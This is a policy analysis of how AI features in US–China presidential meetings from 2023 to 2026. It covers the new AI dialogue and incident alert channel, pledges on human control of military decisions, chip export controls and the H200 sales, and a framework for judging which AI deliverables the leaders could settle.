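# The AI agenda at US–China leaders' meetings: chips, military guardrails and limits on the frontier race

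## The US–China meetings on AI since 2023

The presidents of the United States and China have met six times since November 2023, including three times in 2026, and artificial intelligence (AI) has become a regular topic. The most tangible result came in September 2026, when the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a direct line for warnings about AI incidents. Another meeting is expected in Miami in December 2026. The leaders meet either during state visits or alongside larger summits. The AI issues raised around these meetings vary little: advanced chip sales to China, human control of military decisions, incident warnings, model testing, model misuse and, as a much more distant prospect, limits on developing the most powerful systems.

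A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Newer models take its place, often within months. Companies train and run frontier models on AI chips, which are processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell or supply listed goods abroad, and since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has applied them to the advanced AI chips that Chinese companies want to buy. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back, which complicates any promise to keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it.

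The United States and China are home to nearly every company that can build a frontier model. *Bessent*, an Associated Press report (Sedensky, 2026), quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". In a May 2026 CNBC interview, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Bessent had said that China was "substantially behind" the United States but that its AI industry was very advanced. The ranking is also a bargaining position. Bessent told CNBC that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were in the lead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

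A rule that both governments followed would cover almost every frontier AI developer. If only one government followed it, that country's companies would complain, with some reason, that the other country was using the time to close the gap. Sedensky reports that President Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development on the ground that doing so would help China catch up.

### The meetings in order

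Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in nearby San Francisco. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI and how to make it safer.

US and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement, common project or rules, as Geopolitechs notes, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

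Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Lima. They affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

After Trump returned to office, the emphasis moved to trade and chips. He met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, but the meeting did not revive the AI talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths (metals that electronics makers need) and ending retaliation against American semiconductor manufacturers.

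The two leaders revived talks on AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026, during the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails while the two countries were competing.

On 20 September 2026 Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The two sides also discussed a formal AI dialogue, according to *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026).

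Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September 2026, with talks at the White House on the 24th. The two governments established the dialogue, promised to hold its next exchange in November, and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough at the summit overall, though analysts saw the new working groups as a useful way to keep disputes from escalating.

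The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside the APEC summit, three days after Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent also described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions, according to a Voice of America report that month.

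Trump and Xi will next meet at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026, their fourth meeting of the year, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). The G20 itself is unlikely to produce an AI agreement, so any AI outcome in Miami would have to come from the two presidents' own meeting. American negotiators wanted to narrow the G20's joint declaration to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade", two delegation members told Patrick (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

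### The AI dialogue

The September 2026 dialogue is the second the two governments have set up in three years. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as the term for AI as a whole, while Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability, so the American name can suggest a narrower and more futuristic subject than the officials have in mind.

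In Geneva, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Geopolitechs reads the Chinese line-up as a sign that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had once treated climate talks, while the Americans came to discuss security and managing risk.

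In 2026 the officials who negotiate tariffs took over the AI talks. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Bessent would lead the American delegation, citing a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources. He Lifeng has been his counterpart in practice, leading the Chinese delegation in New York, where the two teams discussed AI after trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). However, the Chinese outcome text of September names no head for either side.

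The AI talks most likely went to finance and trade officials because they already had a working channel. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reported that Bessent, Greer and He spoke by video for more than an hour in July to prepare Xi's visit. Adding AI to their agenda was easier than rebuilding the Geneva format with new people. The US Treasury also has its own stake in AI. As new models became much more capable in the spring of 2026, it worked with the eleven largest American banks to make sure they patched weaknesses in their systems, and it planned to do the same with smaller banks, The Daily Signal reports.

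One drawback of this arrangement is that Bessent cannot relax chip controls on his own, and these were China's main complaint in Geneva. When CNBC asked him in May about approvals for the H200, an Nvidia AI chip, he said that he knew nothing about them and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. To offer China a concession on chips, he would first have to persuade a colleague. Another drawback is that the same team handles both trade and AI, so a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could also stop the AI talks. However, Bessent and He can put a text before their presidents, which a meeting of technical specialists might not be able to do.

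Both governments say the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", wording that gives it no power to decide anything. Officials have given more detail in speeches and interviews, and their emphasis has shifted. In May, Bessent spoke of best practices that would keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", which would include criminals and terrorists. Semafor presented this as the aim of the talks. By his speech of 10 November, the list had grown. He now expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, to make sure that people stay in charge of the technology, and to set up the direct channel for alerts.

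China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has emphasized misuse. After the Washington meeting he said that the presidents had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent said something similar in May. Misuse by third parties is probably the easiest subject for the two governments to agree on, because neither has to give anything up to oppose it.

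American officials have been just as clear about what they do not want from the talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the Washington meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress SI. Bessent told CNBC in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the work and then "roll those out to the world". Beijing would be unlikely to describe the work that way. No official from either side offered in these remarks to discuss chip controls or any limit on training in the dialogue.

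### How an outcome comes about

Officials negotiate most of the text of an agreement before the leaders meet, and they prepare outcomes, called deliverables, for the leaders to announce. The Chinese account of the Washington visit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh of eight items, between police cooperation against drugs and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

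The Washington meeting, for example, followed talks between senior officials. Reports of planned AI talks appeared in July, and Bessent, Greer and He held a video call later that month. They met in New York on 20 September, where Bessent proposed the alert mechanism, and he and Greer told reporters that the groundwork for the presidents was in place. The presidents met on 24 September.

The leaders give authority to what their teams negotiate. In the Chinese text on trade, the two presidents "endorse the outcomes" of the talks and instruct officials to carry them out. This endorsement matters inside each government because ministries that had no part in the negotiation then know that the matter is settled. A leader can also change things late or announce something that nobody has prepared. The "minimum guardrails" of Shenzhen look like an example of this. They reached the public through a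 television interview, and Trump said that the two men had not gone into the definition.

Each government then publishes a readout, its own account of the meeting. The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday night, 25 September, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese release came out after Xi's visit ended (Xinhua, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026). On AI, the two accounts match closely, apart from the name of the technology and small differences in wording. But a readout is not a treaty, and neither president signs the other's version. Where the accounts match, the match is good evidence that officials settled a text together. A point that appears in only one account is weaker evidence of an agreement, and a remark to a journalist is weaker still.

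DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views on the May meeting, refers in its introduction to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Trump and Xi discussed one of these channels, a Board of Trade, at that meeting. Their officials agreed in September on how to put it into operation, and it held its first meeting on 13 November.

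The AI dialogue followed the same path until September, after which there is little public record. Both texts from that month refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments count the New York talks, or some other contact, as the first. On 17 November, two days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the exchange was still pending, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A few days earlier, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had referred to a "Shenzhen dialogue", so officials may count their conversations around the leaders' meeting as the promised exchange. No report of a separate session had come to light by 5 December 2026, though officials may have met without announcing it, and such a meeting could still have been useful. Anyone preparing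 the AI part of the Miami meeting would need to find out whether and how the exchange took place before proposing that the presidents welcome the dialogue's progress.

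## Choosing what the leaders can settle

Leaders' meetings also have to cover tariffs, Taiwan and drug smuggling, so the presidents will settle one or two AI items at most. Discussing an item they cannot settle leaves less time for one they can. The choice of items starts with what each government has already asked for and refused.

### The American position

Shortly before his White House talks with Xi on 24 September 2026, Trump wrote on social media that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He continued, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). A week earlier, he had said that the United States already had guardrails for regulating and prosecuting AI companies. Trump is therefore unlikely to accept a common rule that changes what American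 companies may build, though he did accept talks and an incident channel.

Bessent gave the fullest American list of subjects on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times quotes him. He expected only an exchange of best practices on testing models before release, and even on keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He left room for more by saying that progress in the technology would require "new areas of risk management", but he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Chips and limits on training were again missing, judging by Newsroom America's summary.

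Everything on Bessent's list is compatible with staying ahead of China in AI, which he has consistently treated as the main American interest. In May he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said the government did not want to "stifle innovation", according to The Daily Signal. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). An American official who proposes an item for the presidents will have to show that it does not narrow the lead.

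Washington has been less consistent about chips. After the May meeting, Greer said that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Trump first agreed that the subject "didn't come up", but Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) records that he then said it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Trump's officials keep chips out of the AI talks, but he may not feel bound to do the same.

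### The Chinese position

Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). According to the readout, he also wanted to continue the dialogue, work with the US to prevent misuse of AI, and keep AI "under human control".

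The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took the last phrase as a sign that Xi was somewhat open to setting boundaries, while Trump argued for unfettered development. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because a government can insist on human control and still build as fast as it can. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported that both presidents had rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow down. Trump may therefore have been roughly right that China shared his position on the pace of development.

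The phrase about not guarding against each other most likely refers to export controls, which China has long criticised for holding back its companies. Relief from these controls is the most concrete thing Beijing wants. The Fudan University analysts call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. They also think China would not accept conditional, case-by-case American approvals in place of fair market access.

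China also claims a right to equal development. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposed blocs and "unilateral coercive measures" that keep others from doing so. China can use this claim to argue against chip controls, and the claim appeals to poorer countries that fear being left out. The claim is also about status. Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* opens by treating the countries as two major AI powers, and the Fudan analysts took Bessent's phrase "the two AI superpowers" as a first public American acknowledgement that China was a peer, although Bessent had also said China was well behind.

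The proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization would give this claim an institutional form. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it to the APEC leaders in South Korea that autumn. Chinese officials said it would coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards and help developing countries build their own AI capacity, and they suggested basing it in Shanghai. For Beijing, such a body would give China a leading part in writing the rules. That is close to the opposite of what Washington wants, since the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and hopes to spread American practices instead.

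Beijing now has a more defensive interest too. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of users access to Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's collection, says that Chinese officials first suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out, but then began to worry that American companies could build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support common practices on misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication. It also makes Chinese agreement on those subjects more believable, because China would be protecting itself.

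### Why the Geneva talks led nowhere

The two governments have already tried AI talks without first agreeing on their purpose. At Woodside, Biden and Xi gave their officials a topic, the risks of advanced AI, but did not say what the talks should produce. When the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, each raised a different subject.

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, a department head at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, led the Chinese one. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) describes a mismatch: the United States sent technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted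 to lift export controls.

That account is slightly off, because officials from China's science and industry ministries were also in the room. But the diplomats were in charge, and the public statements afterwards fit Singer's description. The White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese statement objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. The Fudan analysts describe the exchange more warmly, as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". They say it covered technological risks, global governance and each side's "respective concerns", which probably included chips.

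No official has fully explained why a second session never took place. The most likely explanation is the lack of results from the first session, followed by the American election. Washington would not trade chips for safety promises in 2024, so the Chinese delegation had little to show for the trip, and the Americans had no agreed result to build on. After Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the second round "was never placed on the agenda", according to the Fudan University analysts.

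Biden and Xi still agreed on their Lima statement on nuclear weapons six months after the Geneva talks, without a second session. They could settle one narrow sentence even while the broader talks made no progress.

Something like the Geneva mismatch could happen again. The September 2026 texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), again direct officials to "exchange views on risks and benefits". American officials can take this as a mandate to discuss dangerous models, while Chinese officials can take "benefits" to include access to technology. In May, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) expected that a dialogue run by trade negotiators would turn to "export controls and model governance". Bessent's November list includes model governance but not export controls. If Chinese officials still expect both,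 the leaders' teams would do better to find out before Miami than during the next session.

Some conditions have improved since 2024. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. Concern about such risks is no longer only American, which makes a useful exchange more likely, although it does not make the two sides' other aims more compatible.

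### Three views of how much to attempt

People who agree that Geneva failed draw very different conclusions from it. Some think China uses official talks to gain time. The Fudan University analysts, who are on the other side of the argument, attribute this view to institutions such as the Council on Foreign Relations and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, two American think tanks. The reasoning is that China is months behind and wants to catch up. Beijing loses nothing from a dialogue that decides nothing, but American officials may hold back measures that could disrupt the talks, and any delay gives China more time.

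The administration showed similar restraint in December 2025, when it paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. CSIS reports that officials feared for the trade deal. Before the Beijing meeting, Republican Senator Thom Tillis said China had been "caught red handed" copying American models by distillation, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Tillis argued that without consequences, the American lead would narrow.

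This is a good argument against letting AI talks govern the rest of China policy, but a weaker one against holding them. Washington announced its tighter chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the dialogue did not prevent new controls. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom the Fudan analysts place in this camp, accepts that safety talks can help relations, provided that the United States keeps tightening export controls. Someone with his views could accept an alert line but would object to granting a chip licence in exchange for it.

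Others want talks confined to a few dangers that neither government can contain alone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues, in a passage MeriTalk quotes, that reducing shared risks requires no "broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests". A criminal group could use a powerful model to attack a bank in either country, and it would matter little which country the model came from. Singer would begin with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would exclude some topics, such as the methods testers use to get models to reveal sensitive data, and specialist biological knowledge that could itself increase the danger.

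The Fudan analysts are sympathetic to this approach. They cite a Wall Street Journal report, published before the Beijing meeting, that the governments were considering three risks: frontier models failing unexpectedly, autonomous weapons behaving uncontrollably, and non-state groups using open-weight models for large attacks. The list is short enough for officials to work through.

Because the talks are narrow, they leave out much of what each government fears from the other. American intelligence agencies call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States, and Trump said after the May meeting that "what they do, we do too". A protocol against criminals and terrorists would not cover cyber operations between the two governments. Its supporters would answer, reasonably, that the governments would not agree to one that did.

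A third group doubts that small agreements can last while the larger contest continues. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, argues in the DigiChina collection that each new control invites retaliation and that the damage spreads to companies and allies. He wants Washington to consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI, so that both countries could harden critical infrastructure against models like Mythos. If Chinese networks stay vulnerable, so does a major part of the world economy. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, wants the presidents to pursue shared safety standards and "AI redlines". He has raised the possibility of restricting superintelligent systems that no one could control, along the lines of Cold War nuclear agreements.

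Red lines also have Chinese supporters. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers in calling for them. They wanted to rule out, among other things, AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Scientists can sign such a statement without giving anything up, so it is stronger evidence of shared concern than of a possible deal.

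The strongest argument for a wider bargain is that it would address what each side cares about, which the Geneva talks did not. Singer calls a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable" and would reject a chips-for-safety trade now as in 2024. The Fudan analysts expect phased, technical consultations on specific issues rather than a comprehensive relaxation of chip controls. They also mention an argument in *Foreign Affairs* that both countries are using the present "strategic calm" to build up their strength. If that is right, a large bargain would last only as long as both found the calm useful.

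These disagreements are mostly about what talks should lead to. There is much less disagreement about the steps that require the least from either government, which are also the easiest for two presidents to approve in an afternoon.

### What each kind of deliverable costs

The easiest agreement to reach is usually a **shared principle**, such as the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, because officials only have to agree on words and no one has to build anything or change a budget. The drawback is political, because critics can quote the principle later. It can be much greater if the wording rules out a programme that one side wants.

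A **contact point** takes a little more work. Each government has to name an office, give it authority to speak, staff it and make sure the other side can reach it. In return, each gets a channel it can use the day after the announcement. Examples are the incident channel and the military crisis communications on which, according to CBS News, the two governments also promised faster work in September.

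An **exchange of information** is riskier because the information can help a rival. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can assist a cyberattack, for example, may reveal what the testers know about cyberattacks. Officials have to decide what to withhold, and companies may own much of what officials want to share.

With **matching unilateral steps**, each government changes its own rules on the understanding that the other will do something similar. Neither signs a treaty, and each can reverse its step if the other does not follow. But each country's own companies bear the cost, and whichever government moves first risks getting nothing in return.

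A **binding limit** is the most demanding kind of agreement. Each side gives up something it could otherwise do and depends on the other to do the same. The limit needs precise definitions, a way to detect cheating and a plan for responding to it.

How useful an agreement is depends only loosely on how hard it is to reach. A working telephone number may do more good than an ambitious limit that no one can check. An easy agreement can also prepare for a harder one. After comparing testing methods for a year, officials would know much better whether they could write matching rules.

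### Five tests for an item

Five questions help to decide whether a particular item belongs in front of the presidents.

- **Do both sides gain?** Each government must want the result itself, since one that agrees only to please the other will lose interest once relations cool.
- **Does each side keep its advantages?** An item that narrows the American lead, or fixes it in place for good, will meet strong opposition in one of the capitals.
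- **Would anyone notice a breach?** This matters most where a government would profit from cheating.
- **Can the leaders deliver it?** A president can instruct his officials. He may not be able to bind a legislature, a company or his successor.
- **Can the text be short?** Leaders can endorse a sentence or two. If an item needs a page of definitions, negotiators have to finish the page first.

The table applies these questions to eight candidates, ordered roughly from the smallest concessions required to the largest. The ratings are judgments based on the positions the two governments had taken by early December 2026.

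| Candidate | Kind | Both gain | Advantages kept | Breach noticeable | Leaders can deliver | Short text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, restated by Trump and Xi | Principle | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI | Principle | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Support for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | Principle | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
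| Named offices for the alert channel | Contact point | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Information | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Pre-release testing rules in each country | Matching steps | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Chips-for-safety trade | Matching steps | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Limit on frontier training | Binding limit | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |

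Adding up the ratings would be a mistake because they don't matter equally. A "no" on gains or advantages makes agreement very unlikely, because it gives one government a lasting reason to refuse. But if neither side wants to commit a breach, a "no" on noticing one may hardly matter.

The **nuclear sentence** illustrates that last point. Neither country's officials can inspect the software in the other's command posts. But a mistaken launch by a machine would be a catastrophe for both countries, and neither has publicly claimed a right to hand the decision to AI. Both presidents command their nuclear forces, and the Lima text already exists. Its weakness as a deliverable is its age. Trump could add his own name, since Biden made the commitment for the United States.

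A promise to keep humans involved in **all military decisions** is much broader. Both countries' forces want AI for tasks where speed matters, such as stopping incoming drones, and a strict rule would slow those tasks somewhat. A loose rule would be easy to sign but hard to apply, because a person who approves hundreds of targets an hour could be said to be involved in each decision. The wording needs work before it goes to the presidents, so the item gets only a "partly" for a short text.

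American support for the **World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization** fails as an item for the leaders because only China would benefit, even though the commitment would be easy to draft and check. China would gain recognition for a body that it proposed and hoped to host, while the Trump administration would be endorsing the kind of global governance it has rejected. Trump could declare support on his own authority, but full membership under a treaty would need the Senate's consent. A Chinese official who presses for it in Miami would probably be refused and might lose a smaller item too.

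**Named offices** for the alert channel are the best option. The governments have already agreed on the channel, both want warnings, and each president can tell a ministry to answer alerts. If one side never names an office or does not reply to a test message, the other will know within days. A government that hides a serious incident is harder to catch, which is the reason for the "partly". Sending an alert can also expose a weakness, but naming an office does not oblige either government to send a particular alert. The leaders could announce the two offices and a date for the first test.

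Bessent has publicly supported an exchange of **testing methods**, and it fits Xi's wish to prevent misuse. But some methods are sensitive, and a visiting delegation could present harmless material and withhold its best work without the other side being sure it had done so. In the United States, private companies have much of the expertise, so Singer wants the government to work closely with them. The presidents can still ask for the exchange in one sentence, as long as specialists settle its contents beforehand.

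**Matching rules on testing before release** would go beyond comparing test methods and require developers to use them. Both countries would be safer if their developers checked whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But a strict rule would be harder on companies that publish open-weight models, which no one can recall after release, and Chinese developers rely heavily on such models to win users abroad. Outsiders could read the published rules but would see less of how officials enforced them. Xi can direct his regulators, but Trump might need Congress for a lasting requirement, and his remark about the Department of Justice suggests that he does not want one.

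In a **chips-for-safety trade**, Beijing would receive hardware it could use at once in return for promises about conduct. Officials can count chips much more easily than they can judge whether a company tests its models properly. The United States would also give up part of an advantage it regards as vital. Neither president can fully determine the result, because Congress can tighten the export controls, and China's own purchase restrictions had kept approved Nvidia H200 chips from reaching Chinese buyers when CSIS wrote in May. Trump has been vague about chips, so the subject may come up anyway, and his officials need an answer ready even if they never propose the trade.

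The best reason for a **limit on frontier training** is that it might protect both countries from systems that neither could control. However, both presidents have rejected slower development, and each country would worry that the other was continuing in secret. The limit would need a definition of what it covers and a way to verify compliance, and a few lines in a leaders' text could not supply either. If the presidents wanted to act on this in Miami, they could ask the dialogue to study what such a limit would require. That would be an exchange of information and would commit them to far less than a limit would.

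## Deciding whether chip export controls are negotiable

Chips could come up in Miami even if no official puts them on the agenda, because Trump left the subject open after the Beijing meeting in May. Washington has also bargained with export controls before, suspending one in 2025 in return for access to rare earths. Whether it should do the same for promises about AI safety depends on how much the controls still hold China back, what Beijing would offer in return, and how much of the decision Congress leaves to the president.

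### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, sorts chips mainly by speed. It uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Many chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long, so their TPP is the same at either length.

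Exporting a chip above the limit requires a licence, and BIS decides applications under a published policy. The policy may be a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse unless the seller has an exceptional case, or "case-by-case review", which means they weigh each application. The president can therefore substantially increase or reduce the flow of chips without changing any law, which is why foreign governments think the controls might be negotiable.

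The controls cover Chinese-owned companies abroad as well as buyers in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says that since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the chips go to an office elsewhere. BIS repeated this on 31 May 2026 because Chinese companies may have been buying Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. According to Quartz (2026), the gap appeared after the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration.

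A Chinese company can also use an American chip without owning it, by renting time on one in a foreign data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes this as the easiest way around the limits on physical exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. It requires a licence if the seller knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

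"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, added up across data centres that share their work, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese customers can still rent enough for research and running modest services, but not enough to train a frontier model. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it supplies Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what online shoppers and social media users see.

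The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the seller files reports.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule and directed its release, which Chinese officials will have noticed. Bessent had left chip approvals to Commerce in May, but by November his department was drafting chip rules, so his Chinese counterparts have more reason to raise the subject with him.

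### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The Biden administration announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls them a landmark in US–China relations because they stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. Under the original limit, a chip needed a licence if it both scored 4,800 or more on what is now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or faster.

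Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted chips but had slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS had put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated how much developers could do with larger numbers of weaker chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test (Access Partnership, *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*), and it became illegal to sell the H800 to China without a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of just under 2,400. It was slow at training AI models, but its fast memory made it quite good at running them.

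The Biden administration's later updates targeted the supply chain. In December 2024, the administration added 140 companies and other bodies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to make diversion harder, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

Trump's policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to China, with the US government taking a 25% share.

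The terms followed in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions for case-by-case review: the seller must certify that American customers have enough supply, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must guard against remote use by others. The Compute Law Blog gives the technical limits as a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. By Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 is under both limits but the Blackwell chips are not.

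| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Licence needed |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Above the ceiling, so BIS presumes denial |

Washington received a share of the revenue in return for allowing H200 chip sales to China, but no promise from China about AI. Beijing may reasonably conclude that it can get chips by waiting for American policy to change again.

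### Why so few H200s have reached China

Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, which would total about 750,000 chips. An American trade official said very few had been delivered to China and Hong Kong by July. In September, Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

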